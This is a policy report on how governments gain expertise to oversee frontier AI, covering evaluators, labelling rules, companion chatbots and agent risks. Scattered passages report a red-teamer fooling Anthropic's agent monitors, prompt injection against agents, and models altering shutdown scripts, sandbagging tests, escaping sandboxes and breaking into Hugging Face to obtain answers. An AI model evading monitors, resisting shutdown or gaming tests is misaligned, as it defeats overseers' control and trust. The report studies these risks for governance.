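The quickest way for regulators to get technical experts is to hire them from companies and universities. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and operates like a start-up inside the government. Governments lose such people to better-paid jobs and sometimes for political reasons. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the new head of CAISI, Collin Burns, after four days over earlier work at Anthropic, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap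 for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

Access comes from a law or from a company's consent, which the company can withdraw. Deep access can reveal problems that nobody could find by testing a finished product. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the software that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how this person, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort.

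Testing takes money as well as skill. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the British institute's July 2026 warning that cheap tests can understate what a model could do in a cyberattack, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". If an AI agent breaks into a test network in 5% of attempts, for example, ten attempts have only a 40% chance of producing at least one success, while sixty have a 95% chance. An official who could afford only ten would probably conclude that the agent couldn't break in. A test of the model alone may also miss what the complete agent can do, because, as Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face points out, better surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

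Institutional memory is the easiest part of expertise to neglect. If a quarter of a team leaves each year, 42% of the original members remain after three years. Written test procedures, records of past decisions and shared software slow the loss of knowledge. The British institute, for example, has published Transect, a tool that helps evaluators trace what an agent did during a test. Without such records, a government can lose what its officials have learned when the administration changes. The United States and China held talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society says this was mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran them, without institutions that had technical knowledge of frontier models.

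### Did rulemaking teach Chinese regulators?

Sheehan makes the best-known claim that regulators learn by regulating. He writes that CAC officials had "only a crude understanding of the technology" when they began meeting companies about their algorithms in 2022. After years of frequent meetings, in which they designed tests and reviewed the results, the officials understood it much better, and enforcement became more streamlined and reasonable.

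The claim is plausible. The draft of the 90% test limited how many sensitive questions a model could refuse, so somebody involved understood how a developer might game it. But companies help write these standards, so that person could have been an engineer at Alibaba. Sheehan has studied Chinese AI regulation since 2021 and talks to people who work on it, so his judgement carries some weight. However, he gives no independent measure of what officials know, and smoother enforcement has several other possible causes.

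Politics could also explain faster approvals. In *Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies* (2026), an interview on the podcast Differentiated Understanding, Sheehan recounts that from about 2023 China's leaders wanted AI policy to put less weight on control. They made the national planning agency a coordinator to balance the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials who have orders to be less obstructive will approve filings faster even if they have learned nothing. Companies also learned from filing, so a developer's fifth filing is bound to go more smoothly than its first.

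Outside experts may have done much of the learning too. The CAC relies on technical bodies such as CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre, and the standards committee TC260. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that academics are often the main carriers of policy ideas in China. Nearly everyone who works with AI knew more about chatbots in 2026 than in 2022, including officials in countries that had no AI rules.

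A direct test could show how much of their expertise CAC officials gain from regulating AI, rather than just from following it. Researchers could give the same set of models with hidden faults to CAC officials and to officials in another ministry who follow AI but don't regulate it. If the CAC group's detection rate rose from 30% to 70% over three years while the other group's rose from 30% to 55%, regulating would account for about 15 points of the 40-point gain. The CAC could run a simpler test with its own records. If its officials have become more skilled, waiting times should fall without a rise in faults found after release. A fall in waiting times alone could just mean that officials had become more lenient.

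Chinese officials very probably learned from making rules, but nobody knows how much. What they learned also depended on what they tested. In an interview summarised in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Zhang Linghan explains that China's frontier AI rules don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The rules rely mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government. Years of checking answers to political questions would teach an official very little about whether a model can help make a weapon. TC260 and CNCERT/CC included weapons and loss of control in a voluntary safety framework in September 2025, so the technical bodies know about these risks, but this doesn't show that the CAC can test for them.

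### Four public bodies compared

| | CAC (China) | AI Office (EU) | CAISI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Relies heavily on outside technical bodies | 36 in its evaluation unit in August 2026 | The US government's largest group of frontier model evaluators | More than 100 |
| Budget | Part of a much larger internet regulator's | Part of the Commission's | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | An initial £100 million for its predecessor in 2023 |
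| Access to models | Compulsory filing and assessment before public launch | Can demand information and evaluate models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Published testing | Lists of approved services, without test results | Enforcement powers began only in August 2026 | Evaluation reports, reportedly paused in June 2026 | Results from over 30 models, in aggregate |

The two budget figures are old and cover different periods, so they are only a rough guide to what each institute can now afford. Asia Society notes that CAISI's agreements with five leading developers have strengthened the case for much more funding, because it now has to evaluate systems that cost billions of dollars to train.

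More legal power doesn't always give a regulator deeper access to AI companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China can keep a chatbot off the market, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can only ask to see one. Yet Asia Society finds no sign that Chinese testers have worked as closely with Chinese laboratories as CAISI's testers have with American ones. Companies may show more to an agency that can't punish them, but they can stop at any time, and voluntary access is least reliable when a test is most likely to embarrass them.

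Publishing a test's results lets other governments learn from it and outsiders find mistakes in it. China's most regular safety tests come from CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry. In July 2025 it released ratings for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, with two rated high risk and nine medium risk. But the tests are voluntary, and ChinAI reports that CAICT anonymizes most of its results, so readers often can't tell whose model failed. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of Chinese evaluations is sometimes unclear.

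Secrecy is better justified when the details of a test could help someone build a weapon. In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The testers also worked with Anthropic on software that detects dangerous nuclear requests. Other developers are learning the method through an industry group, so a government can share a safeguard without publishing the test behind it.

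### Expertise without rules

The UK AI Security Institute is the clearest evidence that a state can understand frontier models without regulating them. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), it began testing in November 2023 and had evaluated more than 30 models by the time it published its first trends report two years later. By October 2026, without a registry or a series of narrow rules to learn from, it was analysing why a model had attempted an unauthorised attack and advising developers on technical practice.

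The institute gained much of this expertise by hiring people who had learned about models at the companies that build them. Britain has Google DeepMind in London and several strong universities to recruit from. A country without such employers might find the institute harder to copy than China's registry.

The institute also learns more about models than about rules. It can find out that a safeguard fails, but it doesn't have to decide whether a company's evidence meets a legal standard or discover how the company's lawyers will interpret a vague duty. CAC officials, by contrast, have handled hundreds of filings. In ACUS's terms, the British institute has excellent information about the problem, while the CAC has more experience of one solution. The UK government uses the institute's findings in policy decisions and in its daily dealings with companies, but companies can decline the advice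 they receive.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started work under these terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have company equipment, desks and internal tools, and that Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks.

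A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. One is Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers and describes its plans in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Another is Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how models behave and published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

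| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training records, monitoring data and researchers | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests |
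| Publication | Can publish its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | One public report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Anthropic decides what falls within agreed sensitive categories | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for non-public information |

METR is also working at OpenAI, where it will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but argues that it doesn't keep Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces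 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agree. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Anthropic's new terms are a clear improvement on its old ones. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's August report under the old terms. The reviewers saw only the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. It made no redactions, but readers had to trust that it would have done the same if the review had been damning.

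Redactions remain the weak point. They removed much of the evidence from METR's study of faster AI research at Anthropic, but METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A regulator can use such a table as a list of what to ask for.

Apollo faces a different restriction. If an OpenAI engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Transluce's silence on internal-only models is probably the most serious limit. The AI Act may not cover some of these models, so the AI Office, like the public, might not learn what Transluce found.

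### Does the knowledge reach regulators?

Evaluators' methods reach governments fairly easily. METR has a technical assistance contract with the AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI, and it discloses that some of its funding comes from the British institute. At least one government unit uses METR's testing software. In September 2026, METR also took part in a briefing for the science committee of the US House of Representatives, together with Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face.

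Outside evaluators are much more likely to share their methods with regulators than what they learn about a particular company. The full version of Transluce's report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the published terms don't provide for sending it to any regulator. METR can teach the AI Office how to measure loss of control, but that doesn't entitle METR to share Anthropic's confidential information.

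In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is close to the company's own warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the same report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and it added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. An official who read only the public version could reasonably have thought there was more time to prepare.

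The simplest remedy would be to require by law that the regulator receive every evaluator's unredacted report, under the same secrecy rules that protect bank examinations. The AI Office can already request information about models within its remit, so it could start by asking for these reports. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Governments will have to decide for themselves whether supporting evaluators should give them a right to see the results.

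### Capture

Regulators who learn about an industry from its companies may come to see it as the companies do. This is the mildest form of regulatory capture, and it doesn't require bribery. It may have happened in China, where officials adopted Tencent's milder term for deepfakes.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and dependent on access that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would normally have to withdraw from an audit.

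In May, METR (2026) published its view that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected the company to revise the public version. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. Its willingness to criticise a company is good evidence against outright capture, but weaker evidence against shared assumptions, which affect the questions people think to ask. Companies can also still revoke METR's access, and only a law could fix that.

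A government can lose expertise when it tries to avoid regulatory capture. When the White House removed Burns over past work at Anthropic, it gained some distance from the company but lost someone who knew how frontier models are built. Rotating examiners between companies is a less drastic way to limit capture. The regulator loses some institutional memory, but less than it would in banking, because much of what an examiner knows about a particular model is out of date within a year or two.

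A regulator can agree with a company without having been captured by it. Chinese officials were right to listen when companies objected to the April 2023 draft rules on generative AI. A regulator can tell good advice from self-interest more easily if it checks the company's claims against a second source, such as its own tests or evaluators with different funders.

### Knowledge in one place and authority in another

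Asia Society uses the term "expertise-authority gap" for the separation between technical expertise and the power to regulate. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) knows the most about testing frontier models but cannot block a release, while the security agencies have far more political influence but less experience evaluating models. In China, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can keep a service off the market, but no single body specialises in frontier risks and has authority over them. The network that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes does not test models itself, although some of its members do.

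The EU may be closer than other jurisdictions to having both technical knowledge and authority. Its AI Office can examine a model and restrict its sale, but the office's evaluation unit is about a third the size of the British institute's technical staff. Hiring 70 more evaluators would be far easier than passing a new law, though the office would have to pay enough to attract them.

A government could give its AI testing institute the power to regulate, but companies might then share less with it. In American aviation, pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them, and the aviation regulator learns from the reports without seeing the pilots' names. An AI testing institute could likewise remain separate, provided that within perhaps 30 days of a serious finding, a regulator had to act or explain publicly why it would not. Without such a deadline, the institute could discover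 a dangerous capability within a week, but its report could sit unread in another department and the government would respond no sooner.

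## Lessons from labelling rules and companion chatbots

Regulators mostly learn only after a rule takes effect whether people notice a label on a fake video, or whether a lonely teenager stops talking to a chatbot when the app suggests a break, because laboratory tests of a model can't show this. Several governments now have rules on both labelling and companion chatbots. Officials can usually report how many apps they have penalised, but it is much harder to find out whether fewer people were deceived or harmed, and nobody has done so for most of these rules.

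### Visible labels and hidden metadata

AI-generated content can carry a visible label for viewers, such as the words "AI-generated" in the corner of a picture, or a hidden one for software to read. The simplest hidden label is metadata, a short description stored in the picture or sound file. A social media platform can read it when someone uploads the file and then add a visible label. But metadata disappears if someone takes a screenshot. A watermark, a pattern that the AI system embeds in the content itself, is harder to remove.

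China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), which took effect on 1 September 2025, require both visible labels and metadata. The metadata must identify the company that generated the content and give each item a reference number. Platforms must check uploads for this metadata and label the post as AI-generated if they find it. If there is no metadata, they must label the post as possibly AI-generated when the uploader declares that AI made it, and as suspected AI-generated when they only detect signs of AI.

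Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's technical bureau, explains these choices in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. The CAC knew that watermarks were more robust but thought many smaller platforms couldn't handle them. To keep costs down, it also didn't require platforms to detect unmarked AI content. Large platforms tested the system before it became compulsory.

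The CAC seems to have learned from its generative AI measures, whose technical test came months after the duties it was meant to clarify. This time the national standard took effect on the same day as the rule, as Singer and Sheehan (2026) point out in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*.

The EU divides labelling duties differently. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a machine-readable way, and *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) notes that open-source providers are not exempt. Those who use AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. In June 2026 the European Commission published a voluntary code explaining how to comply, and about 190 organisations had signed it by August. According to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation,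 the maximum fines for breaching Article 50 are the same as for breaching the duties on general-purpose models.

| | China | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden marks | Metadata compulsory, watermarks encouraged | Any robust machine-readable method |
| Visible labels | AI content that might mislead the public | Deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest |
| Platforms | Must check uploads and add labels | No direct duty, though a separate law on online platforms lists labelling as one way to reduce risks |
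| Private users | Must declare AI content when they post it | Exempt |
| Start | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for marking by systems already on the market |

China's first duty to label synthetic media applied more than six years before the EU's duty to disclose deepfakes, but it was vague. China's precise, mandatory standard applied less than a year before the EU's duty. The first duty came 11 months after the face-swap video of February 2019, the Chinese standard after 79 months, and the EU's duty after 90.

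### What Chinese officials have counted

The CAC began enforcing the measures less than three months after their start. Digital Policy Alert records warnings, correction orders and app-store removals on 25 November 2025. In February 2026 officials announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, TechNode reported. In April the CAC penalised those responsible at three ByteDance services, but its statement gave no details of the penalties, according to Reuters. One of the three was Catbox, known in China as Maoxiang, an app for talking to AI characters (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*).

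The most informative case involved a much smaller company in Sichuan. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) describes the company's small app inside WeChat, which generated text and images without visible labels or metadata. The files that users exported had no visible labels either, and officials had evidently checked these files as well as what the app showed on screen. In a decision published in September, they ordered the app offline, partly because the company had also skipped a security assessment.

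The large totals are less useful. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that a national campaign removed more than 5.61 million items and dealt with over 2,400 websites and apps. But the campaign also covered violent content, impersonation and harm to children, so the total doesn't show how many items lacked a label. Removals could also rise because people posted more fakes, inspectors looked harder or detection software improved.

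Yu also reports that in the first four months, major AI services labelled more than 150 billion items and major platforms added notices to more than 220 million posts. We can't tell what share of AI-generated posts the platforms caught without knowing how many there were. They missed about 24 million if they caught 90%, and more than 500 million if they caught 30%.

The closest thing to an outcome measure is a survey of internet users that TC260's secretariat ran a month after the labelling rules started. Of those surveyed, 76.4% had noticed more labels and 60% thought the labels helped them identify AI content. The first result is decent evidence that labels became more common. The second shows only that people feel better informed. Researchers would have to test whether users can tell real posts from fake ones to check that belief.

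### What an audit of European platforms found

Independent researchers have measured labelling more directly in Europe. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026. They collected 10,722 posts, mostly by searching for words linked to public risks, such as "war" and "flood", and examined 500 by hand. Of the 400 that came from risk-related searches, 43 were deepfakes. The platforms had labelled only 14 of those 43 (33%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 48%.

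Deepfakes made up about 11% of the posts from those searches. Without the 14 labelled ones, the share is still about 7.5%, so the absence of a label is weak evidence that a post is real. People may not realise this. Some studies reviewed by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that labels can make viewers more likely to believe unlabelled, misleading AI content and less likely to believe true claims that come with AI images. Other studies found that labels help people recognise AI content and can help counter misinformation. A government that counts labels can't assume that more of them will mean less deception.

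The researchers also uploaded 17 images and videos from ten AI tools. Free software could detect an AI signal in 15 of the 17 files, yet the platforms labelled only 36 of 59 uploads. Instagram did best, labelling 14 of 17, though it put several of those labels only in the post's description. X labelled 7 of 17.

Kling, a video generator from China's Kuaishou, put metadata in its files, but the platforms labelled only one of seven uploads. One possible reason is that China's standard has its own metadata format, while TikTok and YouTube say they look for C2PA, an industry format more common in the West. If so, labels could fail when a video crosses a border, even if companies fully comply with the rules in each country.

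Labels also get lost when people copy files. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, most of the original signals were gone, although those that Google's and OpenAI's own tools can detect survived. Someone could therefore save a fake from one platform and post it on another, where software would have far fewer signals to detect. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) explains that EU election guidance recommends keeping labels when content is re-shared, but only on the same platform. China requires visible labels in downloaded files, but lets users request copies without them if they accept responsibility for labelling the content. The company must then keep a log for at least six months.

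Labelling in Europe has probably improved. In an earlier upload test in 2026, the publication Indicator found automatic labels on 14% of uploads to Instagram, about a third to TikTok and roughly half to YouTube. In September the figures were 82%, 59% and 63%. But the two tests used different AI tools, and the AI Act can't explain much of any improvement. As Lewis Silkin explains, its marking duty did not yet apply in September to systems already on the market. The Act also puts no direct duty on the platforms that did the labelling.

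### Watermarks that outsiders can't check

Text is harder to label because people usually copy the words without the file. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) examines a watermarking method that Google uses in Gemini and that Anthropic announced in August 2026 for new Claude models. When several next words would be acceptable, a secret key makes some of them slightly more likely to be chosen. A detector with the same key checks whether those words appear more often than chance would predict.

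Suppose half the words in a text would be favoured by chance, and the watermark raises this to 60%. In a 50-word passage the difference is 1.4 standard deviations, which could easily be luck. In 400 words it is four standard deviations, which is very unlikely to be luck. Code and short factual answers give the model little choice of words, so the signal is weaker. Nemecek and colleagues tested an open-source version on two models and found that detection in code was close to guessing. The watermark reduced the correctness of one model's code by three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other's. On ordinary prose, it made no more difference than changing the random seed.

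These results were measured on the published method, not on Google's or Anthropic's own versions. Outsiders can't compare Claude's answers with and without the watermark. They also can't rule out that a company uses a different key for each customer, which would let it trace a text to its source. Anthropic says its watermark can't identify anyone. To check this, an auditor would need to see how the company assigns its keys, and Nemecek and colleagues recommend accredited audits for that reason. Anthropic plans to offer a public detector, which would at least let people measure how often the detector is wrong.

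### China's companion rule

Companion chatbots imitate a friend, partner or relative, and some users become very attached to them. China's official response began with a draft rule at the end of December 2025, which had little Chinese evidence behind it. Singer and Sheehan report that China had not had a highly publicised death linked to a chatbot, and that its policy discussions often cited an American case instead. In that case, the mother of a Florida teenager who died by suicide sued the companion service Character.AI, alleging that one of its characters had subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. In September 2025, TC260 added dependence on humanlike AI to its list of AI risks.

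In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors by Chinese researchers, over 20% agreed that they only wanted to chat with AI and not with real people, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). The figure is worrying, but we can't tell from it whether chatbots made children withdraw from other people or withdrawn children turned to chatbots.

The draft covered AI that imitates human personality and engages in "emotional interaction", a definition that could have included almost any chatbot. If a user clearly raised self-harm, a human employee had to take over the conversation. This would have been very difficult for a large service. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, staff at a service with 100 million weekly users would have to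 take over conversations with about 150,000 people a week. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum also warned that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse.

The CAC and four other bodies issued the final text on 10 April 2026. Concordia AI identifies three important changes. The rule now covers only services that provide "continuous emotional interaction", with exemptions for tools such as tutoring bots. In a crisis, companies must take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact, but no employee has to take over. Protection of minors became stricter, as companies may not offer them virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a parent's consent.

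As with the generative AI measures, officials made these changes after consultation alone. They had good reason to drop a duty that few companies could meet, but had no trial showing that the softer duty protects people in crisis. They also reused familiar tools. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026), an article in Economic Information Daily, reports that the rule includes security assessments and algorithm filing, and encourages a sandbox for testing such services. The rule also forbids companies from flattering users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer.

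### What companies switched off

Large companies had begun withdrawing their companion features before the rule took effect on 15 July 2026. Tencent removed the feature from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). Alibaba shut down Qianwen's companion feature on 15 July. ByteDance ended the feature in Doubao the same day but gave users three months to move their data to a sister app, Maoxiang, which the CAC had penalised over labelling in April.

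The companies described these changes as product updates, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, but the timing makes it very likely that the rule contributed. Companies with general-purpose chatbots may have found it cheaper to drop one feature than to meet a set of new duties, but a company that depends on companion chatbots doesn't have that option.

The withdrawals are the clearest change after any of the companion rules, but they don't show that users are better off. Sixth Tone reports that many people moved from Doubao and Qianwen to several other chatbots, which began checking identity documents. The checks may keep children away from virtual partners, but adults who moved may now be using an app whose main purpose is to create an emotional bond. Researchers would need to follow the same people before and after the move to learn whether they spend less time with chatbots or feel less dependent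 on them.

China had acted against companion apps before, mostly over sexual content. The AI company MiniMax withdrew its companion app Glow from several app stores in April 2023 because of pornographic conversations. In June 2025, Shanghai officials summoned the operators of the chat app Zhumengdao over suggestive content that harmed minors. The CAC's existing powers suited such cases well, because whether a text is obscene doesn't depend on who reads it. Unhealthy dependence on a chatbot is harder to police with those powers, because each message may be harmless by itself.

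### California, Utah and the EU

California passed its companion chatbot law, SB 243, in October 2025. Operators must have a procedure for handling suicidal users and refer them to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Users harmed by a violation can sue the operator. Singer and Sheehan contrast this with China's approach, in which officials prescribe more of the safeguards and check compliance themselves.

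These cases suggest that liability may work best for continuing harm to individuals, and technical rules for larger threats. A company facing lawsuits can choose the safeguard that best suits its product, and lawyers may obtain internal records that a regulator would never see. However, a court usually steps in after someone has been harmed, and the family then has to show that the chatbot contributed to the harm.

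Utah started with a narrower problem, chatbots that appear to offer therapy. In 2024 the state opened an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which chose mental health as its first subject and consulted therapists and companies. The office can make temporary agreements that soften the penalties for a company testing a product. Its first agreement was with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health app for teenagers.

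Utah's legislature used the work of the state's AI policy office to write a law on mental health chatbots, which took effect in May 2025. The chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and suppliers may not sell users' health information. A supplier accused of practising therapy without a licence may have a defence if it files a safety policy and follows it, including by involving licensed therapists in development. Like a penalty default, this gives companies a reason to reveal how they manage risk. The office's programme seems to have helped Utah write a more precise rule, but the law passed less than a year after the office opened, so no full-year product trial could have informed it.

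The EU has no law specifically for companion chatbots. The AI Act bans systems that manipulate people or exploit their age or other vulnerabilities, if the systems are likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026, chatbots must also make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious. Neither provision requires break reminders or a crisis procedure. In November 2025, a non-binding European Parliament resolution called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents consent.

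| | China | California | Utah | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 15 July 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 7 May 2025 | 2 February 2025 (manipulation ban); 2 August 2026 (disclosure) |
| Months after the Character.AI lawsuit of October 2024 | 21 | 14 | 6.5 | 3 and 21 |
| Crisis duty | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Refer to crisis services | None, but a filed safety policy can support a legal defence | None specific to chatbots |
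| Break reminder | After two hours | Every three hours for known minors | None | None |
| Main enforcement | Inspections and orders by officials | Private lawsuits | State fines of up to $2,500 per violation | Regulators' fines |

On this measure China, usually the fastest, was slower than an American state. The comparison makes Utah and the EU look better than they should, because Utah's law doesn't cover most companions and the EU's ban is hard to apply to them. Counting from the October 2024 lawsuit also makes every government look faster. Twenty months earlier, in February 2023, Italy's data protection authority had already ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined the developer €5 million. As with ChatGPT, the older law covered age checks and the use of data, but not whether the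 product encouraged dependence.

Singer and Sheehan call the Chinese and American approaches parallel experiments, and as of February 2026 neither had been tested at scale. No authority appears to have published evidence since then that any of these rules reduced self-harm or dependence. California operators must start filing annual reports in July 2027, including how often they referred users to crisis services. But a rise in referrals could mean that more users were in distress or that the software was better at detecting them. Comparing countries won't show whether the rules work either, because the apps, users and health services differ.

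Companies could test some of the duties much more cleanly, for example by randomly assigning adults to a reminder after one, two or three hours. If 10% of users normally spend more than two hours a day with a companion, comparing groups of about 13,500 people would have a good chance of detecting a fall to 9%. Suicide is far too rare for such a test. If 10 users in 100,000 died by suicide each year, detecting a 20% reduction would require following about 3.5 million users in each group for a year. Regulators can therefore find out fairly quickly whether reminders reduce heavy use, but for crisis duties they will have to rely on close investigation of individual cases and on what clinicians already know.

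## Responses to AI agents and dangerous cyber capabilities

Companion apps attracted users over several years, so a government that acted late could still protect many people. Two developments in 2026 gave governments less time. Early in the year, large numbers of people in China began running AI agents on their own computers. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Because agents spread one installation at a time, officials had cases to learn from. With Mythos, much of the danger to everyone else depended on one company's decision about who could use it.

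### China's warnings about OpenClaw

OpenClaw is open-source software that connects a language model to a user's files, programs and online accounts so the model can carry out tasks. An agent that misunderstands a request may delete the wrong folder, while a chatbot would only give a bad answer. Agents are also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page. An agent that reads the page may follow them and send out the user's private data.

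Chinese agencies reacted quickly. Most of the dates below come from Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. Information on the May guidelines comes from a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Document | Issued by | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Warning of "relatively high security risks" in some versions of OpenClaw | Industry ministry's vulnerability database | Advice |
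| Mid-March | Warning about prompt injection, malicious plugins and misread requests | CNCERT/CC | Advice |
| A week later | "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" (OpenClaw's mascot is a lobster) | Ministry of State Security | Advice |
| Spring | Draft practice guide, covering everything from installation to removal | TC260 | Recommended practice |
| May | Guidelines on agents | CAC and other bodies | Policy, with no penalties of its own |
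| 14 September | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | TC260 | Guidance |

None of these documents is a regulation. Under China's law on administrative penalties, only laws, regulations and formal rules can create a penalty, so an official who wanted to punish a developer would have to find a breach of some other rule. The May guidelines come closest to a set of duties. Under them, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

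The older rules fit agents badly. China's generative AI measures apply to companies that offer a service to the public, whereas people can download OpenClaw and connect it to a model of their choice. An industry alliance has therefore concentrated on cloud companies, which rent out the computers that many agents run on, collecting good practices from them and testing their security. Thirteen Chinese companies also signed voluntary commitments on agent safety in early February.

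Quick advice was a sensible first response, since users could fix many of the problems by updating the software or limiting its permissions. It also reached many people, with WeChat users forwarding a *People's Daily* report on the CNCERT/CC warning more than 100,000 times. It is unclear whether they then changed their settings, and advice does nothing about people who use agents to attack others.

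Ten months after the first warning, China did not appear to have a binding rule written specifically for agents, so it has been slower to respond to them than it was to ChatGPT. Preparations are under way, though. TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March and made agents one of its priorities for 2026. CAICT tested agents that run on users' devices and found that they rarely generated harmful content. But many had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks, a problem that a test of a chatbot's answers would miss.

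### What China's safety framework says about loss of control

TC260 has published a new version of its safety framework every September since 2024, and the passages on losing control of AI have become much less hypothetical. The 2024 version stated that one couldn't rule out a future AI that acquired resources on its own, copied itself and sought power. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control.

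TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states in its preface that AI has begun to show a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models optimise and improve themselves, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed their ability to predict and control it. The framework also cites industry reports of models that altered the shutdown script to keep working after an order to stop, and of others that deliberately did worse when they recognised a test. In another reported case, a model trying to raise its test score broke out of its isolated environment into a real system.

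The last case closely resembles OpenAI's accident in July. According to The Paper's *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* (2026), the agents found that downloading the answers was the quickest way to solve their task, and several broke into Hugging Face together to get them.

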